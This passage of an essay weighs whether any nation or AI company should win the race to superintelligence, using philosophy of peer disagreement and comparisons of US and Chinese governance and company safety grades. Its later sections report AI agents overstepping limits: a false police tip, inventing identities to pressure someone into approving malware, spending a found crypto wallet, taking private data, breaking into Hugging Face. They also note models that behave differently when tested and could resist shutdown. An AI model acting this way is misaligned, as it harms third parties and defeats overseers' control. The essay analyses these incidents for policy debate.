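Not all philosophers think patriotism has to work like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defend limited forms of it, while others, including Keller, reject it entirely. Cato Unbound's *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* (2008) compares citizens who die for their country with parents who die for their children. Parents don't need to think their children are better than other people's, so a patriot of this kind may not need to deceive himself about his country's merits.

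But someone who loves America in this way has only a relative reason to want it to win the AI race, which needn't persuade anyone in Brazil. Keller's argument is a bigger problem for people who say that their country's victory would be best for everyone but would still support it if that were false. It could apply to companies too. A founder who thinks of herself as serving humanity but would never step aside for a more careful rival needs to believe that her own company is the most careful, while a founder who would step aside doesn't.

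### When an equal disagrees

The argument from disagreement doesn't depend on how anyone came to their belief:

1. My rival is about as well placed as I am to judge who should win.
2. My rival and I disagree.
3. People who disagree with someone as well placed as themselves should move toward that person's view.
4. So I should move toward my rival's view.

Philosophers use the term "epistemic peer" for someone as well placed as you are to judge a question. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defines a peer as someone you think is as likely to be right as you are if the two of you disagree.

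Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, gives an everyday example. Two friends regularly split restaurant bills in their heads, and when they have disagreed in the past, a calculator has shown each to be right equally often. Tonight one calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Almost everyone agrees that the first friend should become much less confident in $43.

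Elga argues that the same holds for harder questions. In his example, you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. You start out thinking that you are equally good judges, but each time you disagree, you are 70 per cent confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right about 70 times and were clearly the better judge, even though nobody had checked the results. Elga thinks this conclusion is absurd and that you should give the two opinions equal weight.

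Thomas Kelly objects that giving both peers' opinions equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence justifies only 20 per cent confidence in a claim. One person reads it correctly, while her peer misreads it and is 80 per cent confident. Equal weight moves them both to 50 per cent. Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. Worse, two people who misread the same evidence and started at 70 and 90 per cent could agree on 80 and think themselves rational.

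Christensen replies that the equal weight view only covers how to respond to one piece of evidence, the fact that a peer disagrees, so the person who misread the data is still at fault for misreading it. Christensen accepts that the person who read the data correctly should end up about 50 percent confident. The disagreement gives her further evidence, and although that evidence happens to be misleading, following it isn't irrational.

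In the AI race, this means that a company with a correct view of its own merits might have to give up some of its confidence, which is a real drawback. But the companies that have misjudged their merits feel just as sure that they have read the evidence correctly, so no company can use Kelly's objection to decide what to do.

As Weatherson points out, the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position like any other. Many able philosophers reject it, so its supporters seem to have a reason, by their own standard, to be less sure of it. The weaker claim that a competent rival's disagreement should count for something is much harder to deny, and it may be enough for the case of the AI race.

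### Whether the rival is an equal

A competitor could escape the argument by denying that its rival is a peer. But it can't fairly reason, "We would be the best winner, they deny it, so they must be poor judges." Christensen's independence principle excludes this. It holds that I should evaluate the other person's opinion "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". (*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement*, from 2016, offers counterexamples to this version of the principle and proposes another.)

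The principle still lets people dismiss some opinions. In Christensen's *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, a man at a music contest thinks that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. His neighbour thinks the opposite, but turns out to be Aksel's father. The man can ignore him, because parents overrate their own children no matter who played better.

The head of an AI company is right to discount a rival's praise of itself, just as he would discount a father's claim that his own child was the best in a contest. But he is also judging his own side, so he has the same reason to doubt his confidence in his own company.

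Christensen also allows someone with good reason to be extremely sure to stay confident when someone else disagrees. If you have checked a restaurant bill repeatedly with a calculator and your friend announces a different sum, you may suspect that she is joking or unwell, since you know that you are neither. But a whole rival company is unlikely to be joking, and the restaurant case depends on a method that almost never fails. Nobody has a method that reliable for deciding who should control superintelligence.

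OpenAI and Anthropic would each find it hard to deny that the other is roughly a peer. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies employ able researchers who read much of the same research. Each knows its own safety work better than the other's, but this is equally true of both. If one company had a long record of false predictions about itself, that would be a fair reason to trust its judgement less, because the record doesn't depend on which company ought to win.

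A company has more reason to doubt its belief when more rivals disagree, even if it doesn't consider them equally good judges. Philosophers disagree about almost everything important, and *Disagreement and Public Controversy* describes an argument by Hilary Kornblith that this shows their methods are unreliable. Something similar applies when five AI companies each think they would be the best winner, since at most one can be right. Any company that claims to be the exception needs a reason that the other four couldn't give just as well.

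People in political disputes can usually find something that looks like an independent reason to discount their opponents. Christensen imagines a liberal who discounts conservative economists because they are well off and gain from conservative policies, and a conservative who discounts liberal economists because universities prefer to hire liberals. Neither complaint depends on the policy in dispute, and both might be partly true. But discrediting opponents is an indirect way of defending one's own opinion, so he expects people to overrate these complaints. He suggests being more generous to opponents than comes naturally.

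It also matters whether the rival really disagrees. Christensen notes that politicians say what pleases their voters and donors, and appointed officials avoid saying things that could get them fired. Premier Li's speeches and President Trump's posts are therefore weaker evidence of sincere disagreement than private emails would be.

### Whether the arguments prove too much

Both sides in the Second World War claimed to be in the right, and a British baby adopted by a family in Berlin in 1920 would quite possibly have grown up to support Germany. Neither fact gave British people good reason to doubt that Hitler's defeat would be good for the world, so neither kind of fact is enough on its own to show that a belief should be doubted.

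Under one of the two rules Christensen distinguishes, you must move toward another person's view unless you have independent reason to think yourself the better judge. You would then have to make concessions to a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and that Elvis told him only people in foil hats can think straight. Because he rejects almost everything you believe, you have almost no independent grounds for judging him.

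Christensen prefers a rule that requires you to revise your belief toward another person's only insofar as you have independent reason to think they are likely to be right. British people had little reason to think Nazi leaders were likely to be right, and good reasons to think they were likely to be wrong, since a government that burns books and imprisons its critics is badly placed to discover its own mistakes.

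The same facts answer the debunking argument. The adopted baby would have grown up among propaganda and censorship, so the British could tell which upbringing was more likely to mislead. Nazi leaders also openly put Germans above other peoples, so they mostly did not claim that their victory would be better for everyone it affected.

This reply is easy to abuse, because people can compare any rival they dislike to the Nazis. China censors its press and punishes dissent, which is a reason to give less weight to what its officials say about their own government. That doesn't justify ignoring what Chinese scientists say about the risks of AI, or what Chinese diplomats say about the effects of American chip controls on poorer countries.

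### When the dispute is about values

Elga's equal weight theory requires less of people who disagree about values than one might expect. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. To decide whether Beth is a peer, Ann should set aside her reasoning about abortion. But she also thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls, whether rights matter and much else, and these beliefs make her doubt Beth's judgement. If Ann sets all of that aside as well, Elga thinks she has no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is on moral questions, so the theory does not determine how much she should change her view on abortion.

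Christensen thinks something might be left, since Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to change one's view fades gradually as the disagreement widens. On either account, competitors who have a lot in common should influence each other most. Altman and Amodei both say they value democracy and want AI to benefit everyone, so each has good reason to take the other's doubts seriously. An American who values elections and a Chinese official who values order under one party have less reason to take each other's doubts seriously.

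Even so, an American and a Chinese official disagree about many facts as well as values. They might dispute whether China is racing, whether a dictatorship with superintelligence could ever fall, or which country would be more likely to lose control of its AI. The argument from disagreement applies fairly normally to such questions, and the answers could substantially change *v*, the value of a rival's win, even if neither official's values changed.

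Philosophers also disagree about whether moral judgements state facts. If they don't, a disagreement about values might not show that anyone has made a mistake. But then the claim "our victory would be better for the world" would partly express what the speaker wants, and people who want something else would have less reason to accept it.

### Swapping the names

The role-swap test is a simple way to look for a double standard. You exchange the names in your argument and consider whether you would accept it from your rival.

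Aschenbrenner proposes that America secure its lead first and then offer China a deal. If a Chinese official proposed that China first get far enough ahead and then share the benefits with America and leave it alone, few Americans would accept. They would point out that nobody could make China keep its promise once it had won.

That doesn't yet refute Aschenbrenner, because an argument can fail when the names are swapped simply because the facts about the two countries differ. Courts, elections and newspapers restrain the American government much more than the Chinese one, and one can establish this without assuming that America ought to win. But these restraints mainly protect Americans. People in China can't vote out an American president who breaks a promise to them. The difference therefore does more to explain why Americans would fear a Chinese victory than why China should trust the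 deal.

The test is most useful for finding the fact that an argument depends on. A good answer names a fact that outsiders can check and that the speaker would count against their own side if it favored the rival. "But we are the responsible ones" doesn't help, because it only repeats the claim in dispute.

An argument can also pass the test and still be bad. American and Chinese companies could each accept "someone will build it anyway" as a fair argument from the other, and both could be wrong.

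### How much weight it takes

In the earlier worked example, a side whose *v* was 0.5 did better by racing, and racing stopped paying once *v* rose above about 0.74. Suppose that the rival holds the exact reverse view, so that it values its own victory at 1 and this side's at 0.5. Let *w* be the weight that this side gives to the rival's view, which one can think of as the chance that the rival is right. This side's victory is then worth

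(1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 0.5 = 1 − 0.5*w*,

and the rival's is worth

(1 − *w*) × 0.5 + *w* × 1 = 0.5 + 0.5*w*.

Dividing the rival's value by one's own gives the new *v*:

*v* = (0.5 + 0.5*w*) / (1 − 0.5*w*).

| Weight given to the rival's view | New *v* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 per cent | 0.58 |
| 20 per cent | 0.67 |
| 28 per cent | 0.74 |
| 40 per cent | 0.88 |
| 50 per cent | 1.00 |

A side that gives its rival's belief the same weight as its own no longer cares who wins. But giving the rival's belief a weight of about 28 per cent is already enough to remove its reason to race, even though it still thinks it is about two and a half times as likely to be right as its rival.

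That result depends on the rival's view exactly mirroring one's own. Chinese officials' public complaints about American leadership are milder than Aschenbrenner's fears about China. Suppose an American puts *v* at 0.2, while a Chinese official thinks an American victory would be worth 0.8 and a Chinese one 1. If the American gives both views equal weight, an American victory is worth 0.9 and a Chinese one 0.6, so *v* rises only to about 0.67. The American should still race, because the official's objection to an American victory is milder than the American's fear of a Chinese one.

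The result also depends on the other numbers in the example. If each side that raced added one percentage point of risk instead of five, racing would be worthwhile up to a *v* of about 0.95, and it would take a weight of about 46 per cent to stop it. The formula also assumes that both sides mean the same thing by "better" and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. It leaves out the possibility that both are wrong, for instance because the two victories would be equally bad.

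Averaging is also a crude way to combine opinions, and Elga says that the equal weight view doesn't generally require it. In Christensen's example, you are 92 per cent sure of something and a peer independently arrives at 91. This should make you more confident, but averaging would make you slightly less confident. Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, points out that the result of averaging can also depend on the order in which you learn things. Suppose you are 80 per cent sure, your peer is 20 per cent sure, and you then both see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true. You end up at 80 per cent if you average before seeing the evidence, but at 72 if you average after you have both taken it into account.

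Treating *w* as the chance that the rival is right avoids most of these problems, but someone still has to choose its value. None of these philosophers offers a formula for choosing it, and the experiments suggest that people would set it too low for their rivals.

A competitor might object that if only modest competitors hold back, the least modest will win. In the worked example, a side whose *v* has risen above 0.74 does better by holding back even if its rival keeps racing, because this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent. But the objection has some merit outside the example. A rival that refuses to consider that it might be wrong gives everyone an independent reason to trust its judgement less, and perhaps to worry more about how it would use its power.

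Outsiders are in a different position. In Kelly's case, the evidence supports 20 per cent, and two peers arrive at 20 and 80. Christensen thinks a third person who sees both opinions and the evidence should end up below 50. The two opinions largely cancel out for her, but she can still examine the evidence. When OpenAI and Anthropic, or Washington and Beijing, each claim to be the better winner, a voter in Brazil or Canada learns little from the claims and has to look at the reasons behind them.

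## Arguments that one winner would in fact be better

The best argument for preferring an American victory to a Chinese one is that if the United States chooses a bad leader, or a bad policy on superintelligence, somebody has both the power and a reason to correct the mistake. This doesn't depend on American leaders being better people. Voters can remove a president after four years, courts can overrule him, and journalists can publish what he would like to hide. China has no comparable procedures. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, and in 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on his presidency.

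The Party's treatment of Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hong Kong's democrats shows how it uses power when nobody can stop it. As described earlier, Aschenbrenner fears that AI would make such power permanent, because a dictator would no longer need people to enforce it. For now, repression takes a lot of people. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that China puts people "all over the place" to check online content and slow its spread. He expected the Party to want a person to check everything even if it had a well-trained AI. If the Party came to trust the AI instead, it would need far fewer people.

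Xi has also needed allies in the army, whereas a leader with robot soldiers wouldn't. By Shih's account, Xi spent an unusual amount of time with military officers when he was a local official in Fujian in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He built them a dormitory and joined an anti-aircraft regiment. By the time he was about to become leader, many of those officers were generals.

### Whether American checks would survive victory

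*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators at home. Congress and the courts have no armies, but they can restrain a president because he needs officials, soldiers and companies to get anything done, and they mostly obey the law. If obedient AI systems did that work instead, a court could still rule against him but might find nobody to enforce the ruling. An election three years away wouldn't help much if the AI gained a decisive lead in three months.

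An American president would still face more obstacles than a Chinese leader. The president would have to defy the courts and the press, which a Chinese leader already controls. Private companies also own the most capable American AI, although the US government might well take them over as they approached superintelligence, since it would hardly have left the first atomic bomb in private hands.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a world in which people can still remove their rulers is worth 1 and a permanent dictatorship is worth 0.2. Suppose also that a safe American victory leads to dictatorship 30 per cent of the time and a safe Chinese one 95 per cent. The American victory is then worth 0.76 and the Chinese one 0.24, so *v*, the value of a Chinese victory relative to an American one, is about 0.32. If the American risk is 70 per cent instead, *v* rises to 0.55.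 The American risk would have to reach about 85 per cent before *v* passed 0.74, the point at which racing stopped being worthwhile in the earlier worked example. Someone can therefore think American checks are weak and still strongly prefer an American victory, because Chinese checks are much weaker.

How bad the dictatorship would be matters even more. If the dictatorship is worth 0.6 because most people in it live comfortably, *v* is 0.70 even when the American risk is only 30 per cent.

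Checks on the American president have weakened recently. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord and colleagues (2026) conclude that Congress seems to have given up its constitutional role to the president in 2025. On their scale from 0 to 1, the legislature's power to restrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the courts' power fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The report also cites Trump's declaration that only his own morality limits his power.

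When the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs, he called the justices "fools" and then imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues say that he in effect circumvented the court. But he looked for another law instead of ignoring the ruling, and most courts in a dictatorship can't expect that. Nord and colleagues also judge the 2024 election free and fair.

Defenders of an American victory can reply that American institutions outlast any president. That would be reassuring if the winner's power built up over decades. But if someone builds superintelligence before January 2029, the president who matters will probably be Trump.

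### What foreigners have to fear

People outside both countries have a different reason to doubt the American case. Amodei has conceded that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI-enabled repression. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that, if so, foreigners should ask whether a country is aggressive beyond its borders rather than whether it is autocratic. China's last major war was its 1979 invasion of Vietnam, whereas the United States has since invaded Iraq and Afghanistan. But China threatens to take Taiwan by force, and it may have fought fewer wars partly because it was weaker.

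The distinction matters less if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. Foreigners would then live under whatever rules the winner chose for them, and how it treats its own people is some evidence of what those rules would be. That evidence is far from conclusive, since Britain held parliamentary elections at home throughout its rule over India without letting people in India vote in them.

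The case for an American victory would be much stronger if an American government kept to the limits on democracies that Amodei proposed in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. But he can't enforce them, and a government that had already won would have little reason to listen to him.

### Who would stop a dangerous AI

Some people think the Party's determination to keep power could make it the safer developer. Their argument draws on Shih, who told Patel about a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang. Ding is one of the seven members of the Party's top committee and is in charge of science and cybersecurity policy. In Shih's paraphrase, he said that China must invest in AI but can't go all out "without knowing what the brakes are."

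Shih thinks the Party fears that somebody, possibly one of its own members, will use AI to take away its power. He expects it to place people in government agencies and companies to stop an AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already has someone who can shut down its AI, though he infers this from the other major Chinese internet companies, which all have such a team.

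An online essay based on this interview takes the argument further. Its author had assumed, like many people in the West, that China mustn't win, but reasons that the Party's obsession with control counts in its favour if a superintelligence is much more likely to escape control than to obey. Amodei has described powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and a government like China's might well see that as an invasion.

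The author also looks for signs that China would slow down. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. It has also publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI, which makes the technology less profitable. American companies, by contrast, ignored a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The author ends up ambivalent, expecting America to win but thinking a Chinese victory wouldn't be much worse.

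None of this shows that China would slow down for safety. Beijing wants its own chip industry and a contented workforce, and it could pursue both while rushing to build a dangerous AI that made it stronger. Shih himself says that Xi wants to win and that the Party will spend heavily on AI. The American record is also more mixed than the essay suggests, since OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The American government has shown less interest in slowing down. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it moved in early 2025 to dismiss all its probationary employees, including most of those working on AI.

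The argument's force depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Say the chance of keeping control of a superintelligence is *p* if America finishes first and *q* if China does. An American finish is then worth *p* and a Chinese one *q* × *v*, so China is the better winner when

*v* > *p*/*q*.

If *p* is 80 per cent and *q* is 90 per cent, *v* has to be above 0.89, and few people who fear a Chinese dictatorship would put it that high. If *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is 20 per cent, *v* only has to be above 0.5. A ten-point advantage matters much more when both countries will probably fail, which helps to explain why Shih's point appeals to people who already expect disaster.

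It is doubtful that China has any such advantage. When Patel asked what would make the Party shut down an AI, Shih's example was one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could handle it. An official watching for forbidden content might miss an AI that said nothing offensive while it copied itself to other computers. Advanced systems can already often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes adjust their behaviour. A superintelligence would have a strong incentive to stop anyone from switching it off, so the ability to shut it down is useful only if someone acts early, on evidence that may look minor at the time.

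Authoritarian governments are bad at hearing that kind of evidence, because officials who report problems risk their careers. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. Within three weeks the government had sealed off the city. It could stop almost anything once it decided to, but it might have acted sooner if it hadn't silenced him. The essay's author accepts much of this objection and says that a worried Chinese engineer would have to speak "up" rather than "out" and hope that somebody powerful was listening. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he could publish his warning, although nobody had to act on it.

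Shih thinks Xi is probably better prepared for AI than American leaders are, because experts regularly talk to China's leadership, and he rates Ding highly. But he says Xi trusts some officials who haven't been very good at their jobs, and that this may be because they depend on him. His example is He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of finance, whom he blames for an enormous property bubble in Tianjin. An official who owes his position to Xi has little reason to bring him bad news about a project Xi wants to succeed.

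The Party's motive is a problem even if the controls on AI work. People whose job is to protect the Party would also stop a harmless AI that helped citizens organise, and they might not stop a dangerous one that seemed to threaten only foreigners.

Critics of China sometimes add that training a model to repeat the official line could teach it to deceive. The essay reports a search for evidence of this, which found no study in which Chinese models were better at deception than their general ability would suggest.

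### A utilitarian view of a Chinese future

Even if China kept control of its AI, today's abuses might be a poor guide to how it would act over a very long future. An Australian writer has tried to judge a future led by the Communist Party on broadly utilitarian grounds, mostly by how well off everyone would be. The writer counts democracy, diversity and human rights only for their effects on welfare, and warns that people who value them for their own sake should take a considerably darker view of that future. The writer begins by wondering whether the preference for America comes only from having American friends.

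Some familiar objections to the Party matter less on this approach. If the future contains trillions of people, the persecution of minorities in this century will be a tiny part of the total. Repression might ease once everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the government. Small drones could subdue anyone who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to watch what people said. Central planning has a poor record, but a superintelligent planner might do about as well as a market and avoid disasters like the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. The writer tentatively concludes that the average person could live fairly well.

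The writer mainly objects that this future would fall far short of what was possible. In the past few centuries people have come to take women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and the writer thinks liberal societies are better at this kind of moral progress. A future shaped by a few Party leaders might be comfortable but stop improving. Taiwan shares much of China's culture and has become a liberal democracy, so the writer blames the Party's system of government rather than Chinese values.

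On safety, the writer reaches the opposite conclusion to the essay built on Shih's remarks. Fewer people in China seem to have thought hard about losing control of AI. America is ahead now, so a Chinese lead would probably be narrow and leave little time for precautions, while an American lead might be large enough for America to slow down. A single Chinese state project could reduce competition within the country, but the writer doesn't expect that to outweigh these disadvantages. The effect on the risk of war is unclear. Overall, the writer prefers an American lead.

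The argument's weakest step is probably the one about minorities. Uyghurs are few compared with trillions of future people, but their treatment is evidence of how the Party deals with groups that don't fit its plans. If the future contains new kinds of minority, perhaps including conscious machines, that attitude could affect a large share of those trillions. The forecast that repression would ease is also shaky, as the writer admits, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when it was secure.

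One reader replied that he slightly preferred a Chinese-led future. He argued that the West has more utilitarians but also more people who believe in eternal punishment, which a powerful enough AI might one day be able to inflict. Another reader cited a survey in which support for such punishment was somewhat higher in China. It is hard to tell in advance which features of a culture would matter in futures this strange.

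### If nobody can control it

If a superintelligence didn't obey its makers, their values might not affect what it did. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 40 per cent of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey question wasn't limited to superintelligence, so the figure doesn't measure how likely a takeover is.

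The formula for *p* and *q* shows that the choice of winner matters less when both countries are less likely to keep control. Suppose *v* is 0.5 and both have the same chance of keeping control. If that chance is 90 per cent, an American victory is worth 0.90 and a Chinese one 0.45. If it is 10 per cent, they are worth 0.10 and 0.05. Raising America's chance from 10 to 20 per cent would then gain 0.10, twice as much as replacing a Chinese winner with an American one.

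The winner could still matter, because one country might be more careful than the other. Shih's readers and the Australian writer both believe that one is, though they disagree about which. People who are certain that nobody could control a superintelligence think neither argument matters. They believe everyone would lose, including whoever finishes first, so the only sensible aim is to stop the race.

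The winner's values might also matter little even if AI systems did what they were told. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list a gradual takeover among the catastrophic risks. In this scenario, each company or government hands a few more decisions to its AI systems because its competitors are doing so, until people no longer control the outcome. This could happen without any system disobeying, and as easily in a democracy as in a dictatorship.

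### What carries over to companies

American companies all operate under the same elections, courts and free press, so these checks are not a reason to prefer one company over another. The closest equivalent inside a company is the power of its owners and directors to dismiss its chief executive.

Companies differ in how well they can check their leaders. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, according to its filings, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the directors, which is a better check than Meta's, at least on paper. OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. Anthropic's trust hasn't faced a similar test, so nobody knows whether its power would be any more effective in practice.

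A version of Shih's argument applies to companies. A founder whom nobody can remove could shut down a profitable but dangerous project overnight, while an ordinary chief executive might fear the shareholders. But the founder could also ignore his safety staff, and nobody could overrule him. Whether he makes the company safer therefore depends on his judgement, and people usually want checks on leaders because they don't want to rely on a leader's judgement.

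The resources companies devote to safety are easier to compare in principle. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise. This counts against OpenAI whichever company one prefers. But a rival that made no such promise can't be judged by whether it kept one, so a fair comparison needs figures for every company. Those figures would still measure effort better than results, since a company could use a fifth of its computing power on methods that didn't work.

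If the US government took over the companies before any of them built a superintelligence, some of these differences would stop mattering, because a company that sincerely planned to use its power well might never get to decide how to use it. But the AI it handed over would still reflect how the company had trained it, including any flaws its engineers had missed. The prospect of a takeover is therefore a reason to give less weight to a company's promises about sharing power and more to how carefully it builds its AI.

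### Facts, forecasts and values

Most of these arguments combine claims that people can check now with forecasts and judgements of value:

| | Between the two countries | Between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether voters and courts can restrain leaders today; how each government treats minorities and critics; when it has slowed AI down | Who can dismiss the chief executive; what the company spends on safety; which promises it has kept |
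| Forecasts | Whether the checks would survive superintelligence; whether repression would ease; who would notice a dangerous AI in time | Whether a founder would stop a profitable project; whether the government would take over |
| Values | How bad a comfortable dictatorship would be; whether democracy matters for its own sake; how much future people count | Whether wide access matters more than caution |

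The facts about how the two countries govern themselves clearly favour America, even after the past two years, but those about their willingness to slow AI down don't clearly favour either country. Someone could accept all these facts and still prefer a Chinese victory if they expected America's checks on power to collapse and Chinese officials to shut AI down in time. Such forecasts leave the most room for self-serving bias, because nobody can test them before the race is over.

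People who shared the same forecasts could still disagree about values. In the earlier example, raising the worth of a permanent dictatorship from 0.2 to 0.6 moved *v* from 0.32 to 0.70, and no discovery about America or China would show whether 0.2 or 0.6 was right.

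## Whether an outside test could settle which winner would be better

In 1872 a tribunal in Geneva settled a dispute between Britain and the United States. During the American Civil War a British shipyard had built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used against Northern merchant ships, and the United States wanted compensation. The two governments agreed beforehand on the rules the tribunal would apply. Each appointed one of the five arbitrators, and Italy, Switzerland and Brazil appointed the other three. The tribunal ruled against Britain, which paid $15.5 million.

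Competitors in the AI race could also let outsiders judge which of them would be the best winner. A credible test would have to meet five conditions:

1. The judge has nothing to gain from either result.
2. The judge fixes the criteria before seeing the results.
3. Both sides accept the criteria.
4. The competitors can't easily stage the evidence.
5. The result is a good guide to how they would behave after winning.

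The Geneva tribunal came close to meeting the first four conditions. It didn't need the fifth, because it was judging what Britain had already done. The existing ratings of companies, countries and AI models weren't designed to determine which winner would be better, and none meets all five.

### Grades for companies

The best-known grades for AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as 0.

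| Company | Overall score | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Anthropic leads five of the six domains, so its first place doesn't depend much on how one weights them. But its lead over OpenAI is small. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether most of the experts put Anthropic slightly ahead or one or two put it far ahead. The two companies also score almost the same on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and is the domain most relevant to who should win.

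The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five. More open companies may also be more careful, but the experts also rewarded openness itself, since answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The institute concedes that it has trouble distinguishing poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. A company can therefore raise its grade partly by publishing better documents. Several companies have recently published fuller safety frameworks, which the institute thinks have "weak teeth".

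The institute itself wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and one of the indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for this. A company that thinks it must build superintelligence before somebody worse does will lose marks for that belief, although the test would have to judge, among other things, whether the belief is right.

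The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. One of them was Stuart Russell, whom Musk's side had paid that spring to testify in its case against OpenAI. This connection doesn't seem to have helped Musk, since his company xAI got a failing grade and OpenAI came second, but nobody outside the institute can check because the experts' individual grades are confidential.

Some companies reject the criteria. Mistral, a French developer that lets people download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The Chinese companies could make a stronger objection, because China regulates AI partly through binding rules, while American companies have relied more on voluntary promises. The institute gave its experts a summary of the Chinese rules, and one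 of the seven, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. Even so, the Index says that a company building very advanced AI shows "complete passivity" if it leaves safety to government guidance.

A Chinese executive might reply that obeying a law is better than making a promise and then weakening it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The experts and the executive could agree on all these facts and still give different grades.

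SaferAI, a non-profit, produces a second rating, which ranks companies by their published safety frameworks. It examines how they identify risks, whether they set measurable limits, what they do when a model reaches a limit and who is responsible. This rating is narrower than the Index and easier to check, because anyone can read the documents. But a framework describes what a company intends to do, and the company can rewrite it. The two ratings also aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in one of the Index's six domains. If both put the same company first, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ratings would be.

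### What AI agents did without permission

The past behaviour of a company's AI is harder to stage than a document. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) repeatedly did things nobody had authorised. The July attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of many known cases.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists two incidents involving Anthropic models. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while making up and performing example tasks on random web pages. That summer, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network. When its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to divert the model, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

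OpenAI's public list of such incidents had 19 entries by mid-October, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian article that draws on Fortune's reporting. In June one model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. Another was supposed to look for public information but got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. OpenAI had just published four incidents from June, three of which it discovered only in August or September.

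Nobody can say how many incidents OpenAI has had in total. Its own page lists 19. California sued the company in November and alleges that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). In September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes (discussed in Parekh's newsletter, 2026). These figures probably don't contradict each other, since they cover different periods and use different definitions, and most of the tens of thousands may be trivial.

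Comparing companies is even harder. Suppose company A's agents carry out a million tasks a year and break the rules once in 10,000, while company B's carry out half a million and break them once in 2,000. A then has 100 violations and B has 250. If A's monitoring catches 80 per cent of its violations and B's catches 10 per cent, A will report 80 and B will report 25. A will look more dangerous, although its agents break the rules a fifth as often.

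This makes it hard to say anything about Google and Meta. Every episode that the Associated Press lists from 28 September to 23 October involves OpenAI or Anthropic, although OpenAI's link to one of them, clumsy attempts to hack a Canadian government website, is only suspected. If Google and Meta have shorter public records, the reason may be that their agents behave better or have less freedom to act, or that the companies have looked less hard for violations or published less of what they found.

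Punishing companies for what they disclose would make the records worse. Scott (2026), writing in Foreign Policy Journal, reports that OpenAI itself privately gave California's investigators the figure of 80. If so, the lesson for other companies may be to count less carefully. (The state may still be right to sue, since a company shouldn't escape responsibility by confessing.)

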